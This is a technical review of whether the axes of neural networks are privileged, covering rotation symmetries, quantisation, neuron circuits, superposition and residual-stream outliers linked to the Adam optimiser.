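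Rotation also helps with quantisation, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits. Four bits allow only 16 values, so if one coordinate is far larger than the rest, the small ones may all round to the same value. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) spreads such outliers over many coordinates with a Hadamard matrix whose columns have random signs. For example, the 4×4 Hadamard matrix divided by 2 turns (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4). In the tenth layer of LLAMA-2 7B, the rotation removed the large outliers from the MLP's inputs. The 4-bit version of LLAMA-2 70B kept 99% of the original's performance on tasks without examples, and its perplexity rose by at most 0.47. These losses come from rounding, because the rotation alone doesn't change the output.

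QuaRot is useful mainly because the coordinates of trained models differ statistically. Before training, they are usually alike. If the starting weights are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, every rotated copy of the network is as likely as the original, so no axis stands out. Training breaks this equality, and outliers appear along some axes. Every rotated copy of the trained model still computes exactly the same function, although its outliers and correlations may be completely different.

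### Hidden neurons

Rotating the input to an activation function can change the network's output. Suppose a small network takes a number a and has two hidden neurons with inputs a and −a. The ReLU sets the negative input to zero and leaves the positive one unchanged, so the two neurons' outputs add up to |a|.

If we rotate the two inputs to the ReLU by 45 degrees, apply the ReLU, and rotate back, the network outputs zero for every input. The first rotation turns (a, −a) into (0, −√2a). If a is positive, the ReLU turns this into (0, 0), which sums to 0. If a is negative, the ReLU leaves the vector unchanged, and rotating back gives (a, −a), which also sums to 0. No choice of outgoing weights could restore the absolute value, because all positive inputs give the same hidden vector.

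Rotating the hidden activations h by Q after the activation function doesn't change the output if the writing matrix V is replaced with VQᵀ, because (VQᵀ)(Qh) = Vh. QuaRot does this to make hidden activations easier to quantise. The activation function must still act along the original axes, so QuaRot can't build the rotation into the reading weights and instead adds a step that runs every time the model processes a token.

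Adjusting the weights can compensate for a change to the hidden units, whatever the weights' values, only if applying the change before the activation function gives the same result as applying it after. Bird (2026), in *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies*, describes the symmetries of element-wise functions as permutations, in some cases combined with sign changes or rescaling. The table shows how these symmetries affect graphs of hidden neurons in some common designs. It treats graphs that differ only in the order of their nodes as the same.

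| Activation function | Changes that the weights can absorb | Correlation graph | Weight graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | Reordering units | Same | Same |
| ReLU | Reordering, multiplying a unit by a positive number | Same | Can change |
| tanh | Reordering, reversing a unit's sign | Same if it uses absolute correlations | Same if it uses absolute weights |
| Gated, as in LLaMA | Reordering, multiplying a unit by any non-zero number | Same if it uses absolute correlations | Can change |

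ReLU networks have a rescaling symmetry because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by c, and dividing its outgoing weights by c, therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. Correlations don't change either, because they divide out each unit's scale.

Weight graphs are less robust to rescaling. Suppose a neuron has two incoming weights of 0.3 and one outgoing weight of 1.2. If an analyst keeps links with weights above 0.5, only the outgoing link remains. Setting c = 2 doubles the incoming weights and halves the outgoing one, so all three become 0.6 and the graph gains a pattern in which two units feed into a third. Scaling every neuron's incoming weights to the same length before applying the threshold removes this ambiguity.

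A gated MLP, the design used in LLaMA models, computes two numbers for each hidden unit, applies the activation function to one, and multiplies the result by the other. Scaling this second number by any non-zero factor, including a negative one, leaves the network's output unchanged if the unit's outgoing weights are divided by the same factor. The sign of a correlation between two gated units is therefore partly arbitrary, which affects graphs that keep only positive correlations.

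These symmetries hold for any values of the weights, but a particular network can have more. For instance, if two ReLU neurons are active on every input in a dataset, the ReLU has no effect on them for those inputs. A rotation small enough to keep both neurons positive then leaves the output on that dataset unchanged.

In a transformer's weight graph, the matrix W links hidden neurons to residual coordinates, so rotating the residual stream can change all of these links even though the hidden neurons stay fixed. Multiplying the weights through the stream gives direct links from the neurons of one MLP to those of a later one. These links don't change under the rotation Q, because Q cancels in the product.

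### Queries, keys and values

An attention head computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value, often with 64 or 128 entries each. The dot product of one token's query with another's key determines how much the first token attends to the second. The head then takes a weighted average of the values and adds the result to the residual stream. Anthropic classes all three vectors as having no privileged basis. The attention weights have a privileged basis because each entry belongs to a particular pair of tokens.

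Rotating queries and keys together preserves their dot products. More generally, any invertible matrix M can multiply the keys if the inverse of Mᵀ multiplies the queries. M can also multiply the values if the output matrix undoes it afterwards, because a head averages every entry of its value vectors with the same attention weights. In QuaRot, Ashkboos and colleagues build a Hadamard matrix into the value and output weights of each head. A rotation that mixes different heads can't be built in this way, since each head has its own attention weights, so it again needs an extra step while the model runs.

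Rotary position encoding restricts how queries and keys can be rotated, but doesn't affect values. It groups the entries of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. A rotation that mixes pairs doesn't commute with this step, so if all the rates differ, the weights can absorb only a separate rotation and rescaling within each pair. For a head with 128 entries, this leaves 64 free angles, compared with 8,128 for a general rotation. Rotary encoding therefore singles out 64 planes, but the two axes within each plane remain arbitrary. QuaRot avoids the restriction by rotating queries and keys after the position step.

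### Activation functions without special axes

Hidden units have special axes only because designers apply activation functions to each entry separately. Bird proposes isotropic activation functions, which change the length of the whole activation vector but keep its direction: f(x) = σ(‖x‖)x/‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the length of x and σ is a nonlinear function of a single number. Because a rotation preserves length, f(Qx) = Qf(x) for every rotation Q. For example, if σ is tanh, the vector (1, −1) shrinks from a length of 1.41 to about 0.89 and becomes (0.63, −0.63). In axes turned by 45 degrees, the same change takes (0, −1.41) to (0, −0.89). RMSNorm without gains also has this form, so it doesn't create special axes in the residual stream even though it is nonlinear.

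The singular value decomposition can then simplify the wiring of a nonlinear network. Bird applies it to a middle layer. Both rotations in the decomposition pass through the neighbouring activation functions, so the layers before and after can absorb them. This leaves the middle layer with only one-to-one links, and the network still computes the same function. Doing this to every second layer removes nearly half the weights of a deep, wide network.

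Bird uses the simplified layers to add or remove units during training, and cautions that an isotropic version of a familiar function such as tanh may not keep the original's advantages. A correlation graph of these hidden units would depend on an arbitrary choice of axes, as would a graph of residual coordinates, even though each hidden unit is the output of an activation function.

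## Do hidden neurons carry more than arbitrary directions do?

An element-wise activation function fixes the axes of a hidden layer, but training could leave those axes without any special content. A network might spread each feature over thousands of hidden neurons, so that a single neuron would reveal no more than a random mixture of neurons. To test this, researchers have compared hidden neurons with rotated axes, first by looking at which images activate each direction and later by measuring accuracy, agreement between networks, and effects on a model's output. The neurons usually do better than random directions, but many still respond to several unrelated features, which makes an edge between two neurons hard to interpret.

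### Early comparisons with random directions

The first influential result, from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013), was that random directions in a hidden layer are as interpretable as single units. A random direction is a weighted mixture of all the layer's units, so this finding suggested that the units were just one set of axes among many. But judging a direction by eye is a lenient test, because a common theme among the few inputs with the highest values along that direction reveals little about the inputs with moderate values. A mixture may respond moderately to many other things.

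Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, instead identified which units of a vision network detected labelled visual concepts, then rotated the layer and counted how many concept detectors were lost. The rotation preserved the layer's information, so the loss came only from changing the axes. Bird, who builds on both papers in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, points out that the rotation test was limited to positive activations.

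### Rotating a layer and retraining the rest

A network may contain interpretable units without depending on them. Brown and colleagues therefore tested whether accuracy depends on the axes. They trained a small convolutional network to 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They then applied a random rotation to the first layer's pre-activations (the numbers that enter the activation function), froze that layer, and retrained all the later layers on the same data. They repeated this with the second layer, and so on through the network.

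Retraining could not make up for the rotations. The error rose substantially, and more so in deeper layers. Rotating and freezing only one layer at a time also raised the error. The error rose by a similar amount in a network whose first layers had random, untrained weights. The rotation preserved the geometry that training had produced, but most of that geometry's benefit disappeared once the vectors passed through the activation function. The trained layers must therefore have been useful because of the particular directions on which the activation function acted.

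The experiment shows that a random basis is a bad one for a trained layer, but several good ones may exist. The poor match between separately trained networks indicates that two runs can reach the same accuracy with quite different neurons. Earlier work had suggested closer agreement. Researchers reordered the neurons of one network to match those of another and averaged the two sets of weights. In wide networks, the average lost little accuracy, as if the two networks had learned the same neurons in a different order.

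Brown and colleagues found another explanation, which is that wide networks tolerate noise and the second network in the average acts as noise. The loss from averaging also shrank with width when they did not reorder the neurons, and even when they averaged a trained network with a random one. The match between neurons stayed poor even at 32 times the standard width.

However, researchers have made the axes agree more closely by training new networks on top of the frozen early blocks of an existing one, with random starting weights for everything above. Freezing two blocks was enough to raise the match between units significantly in both a convolutional network and a vision transformer. Others could use the same procedure to compare neuron graphs from several training runs node by node.

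In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) also give a theoretical argument for agreement. They prove that if two minimal networks solve the same sufficiently hard task, and a linear map plus an offset can turn one network's activations into the other's, then their privileged axes also align. Brown and colleagues' networks don't clearly meet these conditions, since the widest have far more units than they need to sort small photographs into ten classes. So their poor match doesn't contradict the theorem, but it does show that ordinary training can end far from the case the theorem covers.

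### Where activations cluster

Accuracy tests don't show whether activations are concentrated near the axes. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* measures this directly. It takes two of the directions that the activation function privileges and rotates a third direction, the "spotlight", through a full circle in the plane they span. At each angle, it records the fraction of activation vectors that lie within a cone around the spotlight. It repeats this for every pair of privileged directions.

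Bird's main example uses a cone with a half-angle of about 26 degrees. With this cone, activations lying exactly on two perpendicular axes would give a peak every 90 degrees and a count of zero halfway between. Evenly spread activations would give a flat line, which in a layer with 24 dimensions would be very close to zero because the cone covers less than a billionth of all directions.

Bird tested small autoencoders, networks that compress images into a short vector and then reconstruct them. He applied tanh along directions other than the standard axes to separate the effect of the activation function from any special status of those axes. The main example had 24 neurons and 48 privileged directions. No activation function came before the recorded layer, so the encoder could arrange its vectors in any way.

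Counts were very low in the untrained network but oscillated strongly after training, with peaks at the privileged directions. Across the networks Bird tested, activations clustered either near these directions or away from them, and they did not align with the standard axes when the activation function privileged others. This is good causal evidence that an activation function attracts or repels activations, at least in small networks that Bird designed to have no other source of special axes. The clustering was uneven. In some planes the oscillation involved about 90% of the dataset, while in many others it was close to zero, so a neuron doesn't necessarily attract activations just because it is an axis of the activation function.

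Bird notes that such clustering over a whole dataset suggests, but does not prove, that single neurons represent single concepts. When he ran the method on subsets of images that people would group together, he found some such neurons.

### Agreement between vision networks, hearing networks and the brain

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to the brain in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*. They first presented the work at a conference, and an article with the same title followed in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* and also apply it to language models.

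The procedure matches each unit in a target system to the unit in a source system with the most similar responses. It chooses the pairs on one set of stimuli and measures their correlations on another. The researcher then rotates the source's axes in small steps, from no rotation to a fully random one, and repeats the matching each time. If the original axes are arbitrary, the correlations stay the same.

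Suppose two systems each have four units that carry the same four independent signals, one signal per unit, so their matching score is 1. Rotating one system by the 4×4 Hadamard matrix divided by 2 mixes all four signals in equal amounts in each of its units. Each rotated unit then has a correlation of 0.5 in absolute value with every unit in the other system. Similarity measures that use only the distances between stimuli would still give a perfect match.

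Khosla and colleagues found consistent axes between individual brains, between artificial networks with different architectures and learning objectives, and between brains and networks for the same sense. Random rotation reduced the agreement. De Varda and colleagues report that the original axes in sensory cortex and in convolutional networks were also fairly close to the best that any rotation could achieve, much closer than the axes of the language models they tested themselves. *Soft Matching Distance*, an earlier paper by two members of Khosla's team, framed the question as a choice between a "convergent basis" and an "arbitrary basis". These results favour a convergent basis for vision and hearing.

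They are also consistent with the weak match Brown and colleagues found, since axes can agree better than rotated axes do without agreeing closely. The matching score is also more lenient because it lets several target units share one source unit, while Brown and colleagues required each neuron to have its own partner.

Why would a brain and an artificial network share axes? Selective responses to faces, places or food in the brain could reflect the importance of these categories to humans. But *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* (2025) points out that artificial networks also contain units selective for particular classes, although faces and food have no such importance for them, and considers the activation function as an alternative cause. Khosla and colleagues point to the practical advantages of the original axes, which need fewer active neurons and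 less wiring to the next stage, and improve generalisation under biologically realistic constraints.

### Circuits through hidden neurons

Agreement between systems is correlational evidence. A causal test changes the neurons and measures the effect on the model's output. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They looked for circuits, small sets of nodes that account for the model's behaviour on a task, in this case subject–verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find a circuit and another 40 pairs to test it. The sentences in each pair differ in whether the subject is singular or plural.

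The output measure m is the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the other one. To test a circuit C, the team replaced the activation of every node outside it with that node's average over a dataset. They then computed two quantities:

- Faithfulness = [m(only C intact) − m(nothing intact)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing intact)]
- Completeness = [m(everything except C intact) − m(nothing intact)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing intact)]

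A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose m is 5 for the full model and 1 with every node averaged. If the circuit alone gives 4.8, its faithfulness is (4.8 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.95. If the model without the circuit gives 1.2, completeness is (1.2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.05. We need completeness because a model may contain two copies of the same mechanism. A circuit with only one copy could be perfectly faithful, but the other copy would keep completeness close to 1.

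Arora and colleagues ranked nodes by their estimated effect on m and kept the highest. They first estimated these effects with Integrated Gradients. This method moves a node's activation in steps from its value on one sentence to its value on the paired sentence, averages the sensitivity of m to that activation over the steps, and multiplies the average by the total change in activation. With Integrated Gradients, circuits made of hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs at similar faithfulness and completeness.

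They then switched to RelP, which needs one backward pass instead of ten. RelP treats the nonlinear factors, such as the attention weights and the scale in RMSNorm, as constants for the given input. Llama's gated MLP needs an extra correction because it multiplies two numbers, u and g. Multiplying each by its gradient and adding the results gives ug + gu = 2ug, twice the actual product, so RelP halves the gradient there. With RelP, about 200 neurons reached nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, counting the same neuron at two tokens as two nodes. The model has 458,752 hidden neurons at each token, 14,336 in each of its 32 layers. Circuits of hidden neurons were also about as small as those built from learned features. The hundredfold difference between activations and outputs also appeared in a smaller model, Gemma 2 2B.

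### Does the difference come from the axes?

Arora and colleagues suggest that an MLP's hidden activations give smaller circuits than its outputs, whose entries are residual coordinates, because the hidden basis is privileged. An example shows how this could happen. If m responds linearly to a layer, each node's contribution is its change in activation multiplied by the sensitivity of m to it. Suppose only the first of four neurons changes, by 4, and m has a sensitivity of 1 to that neuron and 0 to the others. That neuron accounts for the whole effect of 4. After a rotation by the Hadamard matrix divided by 2, all four units change by 2 and m has a sensitivity of 1/2 to each. Each unit contributes 1 to the same total of 4, so a complete circuit needs all four.

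The matrix V that produces an MLP's output has a similar effect. Each hidden neuron adds a multiple of one column of V to the stream, and that column usually has non-zero entries in most of the 4,096 coordinates. Preserving one neuron's contribution exactly can therefore require thousands of output nodes.

An appendix compares the distributions of estimated effects for hidden activations and MLP outputs. Hidden activations had a wider spread of scores and more extreme values, so the few highest scores accounted for more of the total. High-scoring hidden neurons also occurred fairly evenly across the model's layers, whereas high-scoring MLP outputs were concentrated in the last two. The wider spread would be expected if the hidden axes carried more specific information. But the two kinds of node also differ in other ways, including the depth at which high scores occur and the number of nodes,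 since each hidden layer is 3.5 times as wide as the stream.

A rotated-basis control on the hidden activations would separate these explanations, because it keeps the number of nodes the same and, with V adjusted to match, leaves the model's output unchanged. If circuits over the rotated units were much larger, the neuron axes would be responsible for the smaller circuits. The arithmetic above suggests that they would be, but positive and negative contributions can partly cancel among rotated units, so the size of the increase has to be measured. Until then, the hundredfold figure is strong evidence that hidden neurons make better nodes than MLP output coordinates, and weaker evidence that they make better nodes than arbitrary directions in the same hidden layer.

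The team also tested whether single neurons have recognisable roles. For a question asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, RelP selected 257 neurons in the instruction-tuned version of the model. The team picked 23 of them by hand for their meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, changing the activation of just one "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. Because the 23 neurons were hand-picked, these examples show that interpretable neurons exist and have effects, but not how common they are.

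### Neurons that respond to several features

The labels given to neurons in these circuits often simplify what the neurons respond to. Arora and colleagues examined the most important neurons for one of the agreement patterns. One late-layer neuron had positive activations at the end of English phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" and negative ones on plural verb and noun forms in German and Ukrainian. Another was negative on plural English subjects and, less cleanly, positive on Spanish and Portuguese plural forms of "to be able to". Grammatical number may link some of these responses, but no single description fits them neatly.

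Superposition offers a general explanation for neurons that respond to several features. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, and every feature affects at least one neuron, some neuron must respond to at least two features. For example, three features can share two neurons if their directions are 120 degrees apart, as with (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron is aligned with the first feature, but it also receives −0.5 from each of the others. If the features rarely occur together, this interference rarely matters, so the network can represent an extra feature with little loss of accuracy. Similarly, many neurons in the frontal lobes of macaques respond to several task variables at once, and their responses change with the task.

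De Varda and colleagues argue that a unit can respond to several things and still carry more information about one of them than a random combination of all units would, so mixed responses don't show that neurons are arbitrary axes. Suppose a layer has 100 independent features of equal variance along 100 perpendicular directions, and one neuron is the sum of four of them. Its correlation with each of the four is 1/√4 = 0.5. A random direction contains a little of all 100 features, so its correlation with any one of them is typically about 1/√100 = 0.1. The neuron's correlation with each of its four features is therefore about five times as high as a random direction's, though the neuron doesn't identify any one of them.

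Neurons that mix several features can therefore pass most of the tests described here, because beating a random direction is much easier than representing a single concept. If a neuron mixes four features, for example, a rotation would spread them over many units. That would reduce agreement with another network that had similar neurons, and it could enlarge the circuits.

### What a shared feature does to an edge

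Two neurons that each mix several features may correlate, and so have an edge, because they share just one feature. For independent features of equal variance and equal weight, the correlation between two neurons is the number of features they share divided by √(ab), where a and b are the numbers of features in each. If two neurons have four features each and share one, their correlation is 0.25. If they have two each and share one, it is 0.5, enough for an edge at a threshold of 0.4. The edge reflects a real correlation, but it doesn't identify the shared feature or provide any information about the neurons' other features.

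Cliques are even more ambiguous. Suppose each feature is independently present on 10% of inputs, with the same strength each time. Features are never negative, so a ReLU leaves their sums unchanged. Three neurons could form a clique because they all share a feature f and each have one private feature (f + p, f + q and f + r), or because each pair shares a different feature (f + g, g + h and h + f).

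| | One feature shared by all three | A different feature shared by each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that activate a given neuron | 19% | 19% |
| Inputs that activate a given pair | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| Correlation of each pair | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Inputs that activate all three | 10.1% | 2.8% |
| Features common to all three | 1 | 0 |

In both cases, any two of the neurons share one feature and have one other feature each, so every pairwise statistic is the same. Both graphs contain a filled triangle, but the three neurons represent something together only in the first case. Counting how often all three neurons are active at once distinguishes the two cases, but a graph of pairwise correlations discards that information.

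Mixed neurons can also create holes. Four neurons equal to f₁ + f₂, f₂ + f₃, f₃ + f₄ and f₄ + f₁ form a cycle in which each neuron shares one feature with each neighbour. Neighbours have a correlation of 0.5 and opposite neurons have a correlation of 0, which makes the graph a square with a hole. The four features are independent, so a graph of the features would have no edges. The hole results from how the network distributes features among neurons, and it would be a mistake to interpret it as a relationship between the features.

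A rotated-basis control doesn't remove this ambiguity. Rotating the four neurons can destroy the square, and the researcher could then correctly conclude that the square depends on the neurons' own axes, even though the features are unrelated. To understand what an edge represents, the researcher also needs evidence about what the neurons respond to.

The data also affect which edges appear. Suppose two neurons share one feature with variance v and each have a private feature with variance 1, so their correlation is v/(v + 1). With the same weights, the correlation is 0.8 on text where v = 4, 0.2 where v = 0.25, and zero where the shared feature never occurs. Neurons can also share features without having an edge between them. In a gated MLP, where activations can be negative, one neuron might carry f + g and another f − g. If f and g are independent and have equal variance, their contributions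 cancel and the correlation is zero.

Graphs of causal influence avoid part of this problem because a researcher can compute them for one input at a time, so only the features present in that input contribute. Pooling many inputs would bring the ambiguity back. Arora and colleagues built such graphs by multiplying a source neuron's activation by the target neuron's sensitivity to it. Their graphs were much less sparse in edges than in nodes. They started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, with up to 500,000 possible edges per example, and needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness.

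## Are residual-stream coordinates arbitrary in trained language models?

Residual-stream coordinates in trained language models are slightly more informative than random directions. The architecture gives them no special role, since rotating the stream and adjusting the weights around it leaves the output unchanged, so the difference must come from training. A few coordinates take far larger values than the rest, and coordinates in general match other models, brain recordings and linguistic properties a little better than randomly rotated axes do. There is good evidence that the optimiser Adam causes the large values, but explanations for the slightly better matches are still speculative.

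### A few very large coordinates

Tim Dettmers found residual coordinates in large transformers with values up to 20 times larger than those of any other coordinate. Elhage and colleagues asked why such values should line up with the axes. A feature along a random direction contributes about 1/√d of its size to each of the d coordinates. In a stream with 1,280 coordinates, a feature of size 20 would add only about 0.56 to a typical coordinate.

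They found the same pattern in their 200-million-parameter model. They counted any value above 6 or below −6 as an outlier and ran the model on 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates had at least one outlier, and outliers were more common in deeper layers.

Because 6 is an arbitrary cut-off, Elhage and colleagues also measured kurtosis. They computed it across the coordinates of each token's vector and averaged over tokens, whereas the earlier example with two sparse signals used the kurtosis of one unit across many inputs. If features lie along random directions, the coordinates of each feature's contribution are roughly normally distributed, and so are the coordinates of their sum, which gives a kurtosis of 3. A higher value means that the axes are privileged in the statistical sense. A value of 3 doesn't prove that they aren't, because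 features whose strengths are normally distributed could also produce it.

Kurtosis was far above 3 in the trained model and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the same activations. However, a single coordinate can make kurtosis very high. Suppose 1,279 coordinates follow a normal distribution with variance 1, and the last has a value of 20. The kurtosis is then about 74, and without the last coordinate it is 3. High kurtosis is therefore strong evidence that some coordinates are special, but we can infer little from it about how many.

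### Normalisation and rounding

LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause of the heavy-tailed activations, because it applies a separate gain along each coordinate axis. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with a single gain shared across all coordinates and no mean subtraction. It performed as well as the original model, and its activations were at least as heavy-tailed.

Rounding error was another possible cause. Computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, so training might favour keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. Rotating the finished model had almost no effect on its loss, which is evidence against this explanation for the forward pass, but rounding could still affect the gradients during training.

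To test that, the team trained two more models with fixed random rotations. In the first, every layer read from the stream through the same rotation and wrote back through its inverse, so all layers used one set of axes while the stream used another. In the second, every read and write had its own rotation. Both models trained as well as the ordinary one, and in both the stream itself had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3.

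In the model with one shared rotation, the heavy tails reappeared in the axes the layers used. In the model with independent rotations, the vectors entering the layers had only slight tails, mostly early in the network. A single layer therefore has a small effect, and large outliers develop when many layers use the same axes. The models reached equal losses even when no common axes existed, which also suggests that the outliers are a side effect of training.

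### Adam and other optimisers

The most likely remaining cause was Adam, the optimiser that adjusts the weights. Plain gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, which measures how the loss changes with each weight. Adam also divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the typical size of that weight's gradient. On the first step, this leaves only the sign of each gradient entry. A gradient of (3, 1) gives a step along (1, 1), about 27 degrees away from the gradient. If we rotate the axes so that the same gradient becomes (√10, 0), the step points along the gradient. The direction of Adam's step therefore depends on the axes.

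Gradient descent doesn't depend on the choice of basis for the residual stream. Suppose a matrix W reads from the stream and has gradient G. In a copy of the model whose stream is rotated by Q, the weights are WQᵀ and the gradient is GQᵀ. A step of size η gives WQᵀ − ηGQᵀ = (W − ηG)Qᵀ, which is the original model's updated weights, rotated. The two copies therefore stay rotations of each other throughout training. If the starting weights don't favour any axes, gradient descent can't introduce a preference, except through learned gains or rounding.

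Elhage and colleagues tentatively attributed the privileged basis to Adam after ruling out alternatives. Caples and Neuhaus tested this directly in a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong. They trained a 12-million-parameter model on TinyStories, a synthetic collection of simple children's stories, and tracked excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3. It rose above 100 with Adam but stayed at about 0 with gradient descent plus momentum, which averages recent gradients and works the same way if the coordinates are rotated.

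The second run needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so the lack of outliers can't be due to shorter training or a worse model. Caples and Neuhaus call the result conclusive. It is strong causal evidence for their small model, and it is consistent with the symmetry argument, which doesn't depend on scale. They leave open how Adam's scaling produces outliers. The result also relies on kurtosis, which could stay close to 3 if a weak preference were spread over many coordinates.

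One guess, in reply to a reader's question, is that the privileged axes would remain if training began with Adam and switched to gradient descent. Gradient descent doesn't favour any axes itself, but it doesn't remove an existing preference.

More recent optimisers differ in whether they treat coordinates separately. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) compares them on a simpler model, the matrix product W = UVᵀ. Rotating both factors, by replacing U with UQ and V with VQ, leaves the product unchanged, just as rotating the stream leaves the product of a writing and a reading matrix unchanged. Gradient descent, momentum, Muon, Shampoo and a version of Adam with one shared scale all preserve this symmetry, but standard Adam and RMSProp do not.

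Muon rescales its steps without favouring particular axes. It takes a running average of a weight matrix's gradients and moves the average's singular values close to 1. If the average is UΣVᵀ, the step is approximately UVᵀ. Rotating the residual stream by Q changes the average to UΣVᵀQᵀ and the step to UVᵀQᵀ, which is the same step in rotated axes. A language model trained entirely with Muon should therefore have no outlier coordinates of the kind that Adam produces. If a developer trained the embedding with Adam and the other matrices with Muon, the embedding could still introduce a preference for particular axes.

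Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* that Adam trains transformers less well after a random rotation of the space of weights. This is compatible with the normal training of the two rotated models, because their rotations mixed weights only along the stream's axes and left the hidden neurons separate, whereas a rotation of the whole weight space can also mix weights from different neurons. The same paper identifies structured rotations that preserve or improve Adam's performance. Adam may therefore benefit from particular axes elsewhere in the network without needing particular ones in the stream.

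### Matching coordinates to other systems

Outliers show that some coordinates differ in scale, but not whether individual coordinates represent anything specific. De Varda and colleagues tested this on residual coordinates with the matching procedure from the work on vision and hearing, again rotating the axes in small steps.

They used 12 models from six families: GPT-2, LLaMA-3.2, Gemma-3, Qwen-3, Pythia and Mamba, which is not a transformer. For sentences, they took the residual stream after each block and averaged it over the tokens, leaving out the first token and any final punctuation or special token. In most of the models, these tokens had vectors orders of magnitude longer than the others and inflated the results. The scores in the table are averages over ten random rotations.

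| Target | What each coordinate had to match | Native axes minus random rotation | Native axes better in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other language models | Coordinates of a second model, on 627 sentences | 0.021 | 12 of 12 pairs |
| Brain, first experiment | fMRI responses to 384 sentences | 0.011 | 12 of 12 models |
| Brain, second experiment | fMRI responses to 243 sentences | 0.019 | 12 of 12 models |
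| Word endings | Correct or incorrect endings on invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 models |
| Syntax | Grammatical or ungrammatical sentences, 12 types | 0.018 | 12 of 12 models |
| Word categories | True or false category, such as caterpillars as insects or gems | 0.046 | 10 of 12 models |
| Senses | Ratings of how strongly a word relates to sight, hearing and so on | 0.054 | 11 of 12 models |
| Emotion | Ratings of pleasantness, arousal and control | 0.032 | 9 of 12 models |

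For pairs of language models, the average correlation was 0.27 in the native axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is consistent, but it is only about 8% of the score. The rest remains after rotation, so it must come from similarities in the overall geometry of the activations. Two Pythia models that differed only in their random seed had the highest correlation of any pair, 0.30, but rotation reduced it by a similar amount, so most of their extra similarity did not depend on the axes.

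The brain scores came from the language network, a set of regions on the left side of the brain. Rotation reduced the average correlation by about 17% in one experiment (from 0.065 to 0.054) and about 27% in the other (from 0.071 to 0.052). These correlations are low partly because the recordings are noisy. Even among the most reliable voxels (the small volumes that a scanner measures), responses to the same sentences in two sessions correlated at only 0.089 and 0.131 on average.

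de Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that gave the best match. It beat the native axes for every model and every target. When they included all language-responsive voxels, the scores in the first experiment were 0.037 for random axes, 0.044 for the native axes and 0.057 for the best rotation. In the second they were 0.036, 0.047 and 0.067. The native axes were thus about a third of the way from random to best. For the linguistic properties and the other language models, the gap between the native axes and the best rotation was larger. The team therefore calls the coordinates "partially canonical", meaning that they are neither arbitrary nor the best available axes.

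The best rotation is a demanding comparison, especially for linguistic properties. A single rotation fitted to all of these tasks scored between 0.58 and 0.78 on them. But the tasks have only 23 targets in total, and a stream has hundreds or thousands of axes. If a linear combination of coordinates predicts each target, and those combinations are nearly perpendicular, a rotation can align one axis with each combination and leave the other axes in any orientation. A high score therefore shows that the model represents these properties along some directions, but it doesn't identify a better set of axes for the whole stream.

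### How widespread is the preference?

In a stream with 768 coordinates, the width of the smallest GPT-2, an average gain of 0.021 could mean that every coordinate improved by 0.021, or that 64 improved by 0.25 and the others not at all. The brain and language tests are even less informative about how many coordinates improved, because each target needs only one good coordinate and several targets can share the same one.

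Another result suggests that a minority of coordinates stand out. de Varda and colleagues trained linear predictors of the linguistic properties on all the coordinates together and measured the kurtosis of the predictors' weights. In every model, the kurtosis was higher in the native axes than after random rotation, so a few coordinates carried an unusually large share of the weight. Because they first rescaled every coordinate to the same variance, this concentration doesn't simply reflect the large scale of outliers.

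Outliers could also have affected the matching scores. Suppose a target is identical to a coordinate with variance 1, and an unrelated coordinate has variance 400. Rotating the two axes by 45 degrees mixes the coordinates and lowers the correlation with the target from 1 to 0.05. If both variances were 1, it would drop only to 0.71. A single outlier could therefore make rotation look much more harmful to the other coordinates than it is. The team also standardised the data for matching, which prevents this problem if done before the rotation.

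The preference develops during training. Using checkpoints of Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, de Varda and colleagues compared pairs of models that differed in random seed and data order. Before training, the native axes' average advantage was 0.003, not statistically distinguishable from zero. By the end of training, it was 0.014. Most of the growth came after about 30,000 of the 143,000 steps, and the advantage was still growing at the last checkpoint. In the small TinyStories model, by contrast, kurtosis passed 100 quickly. The Pythia and TinyStories models are too different for a firm comparison, but the difference in timing is some reason to think that outliers and the weaker preference develop separately.

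Adam may contribute to both. De Varda and colleagues suggest that, because Adam scales each weight's update separately, a residual coordinate could end up receiving most of its input from a few hidden neurons. The coordinate would then respond to similar things to those neurons. Since the architecture fixes the hidden neurons' axes, and these neurons can agree between models, residual coordinates could also agree. The team hasn't tested this. Repeating the matching procedure on the two TinyStories models would be a useful start, because only one used Adam.

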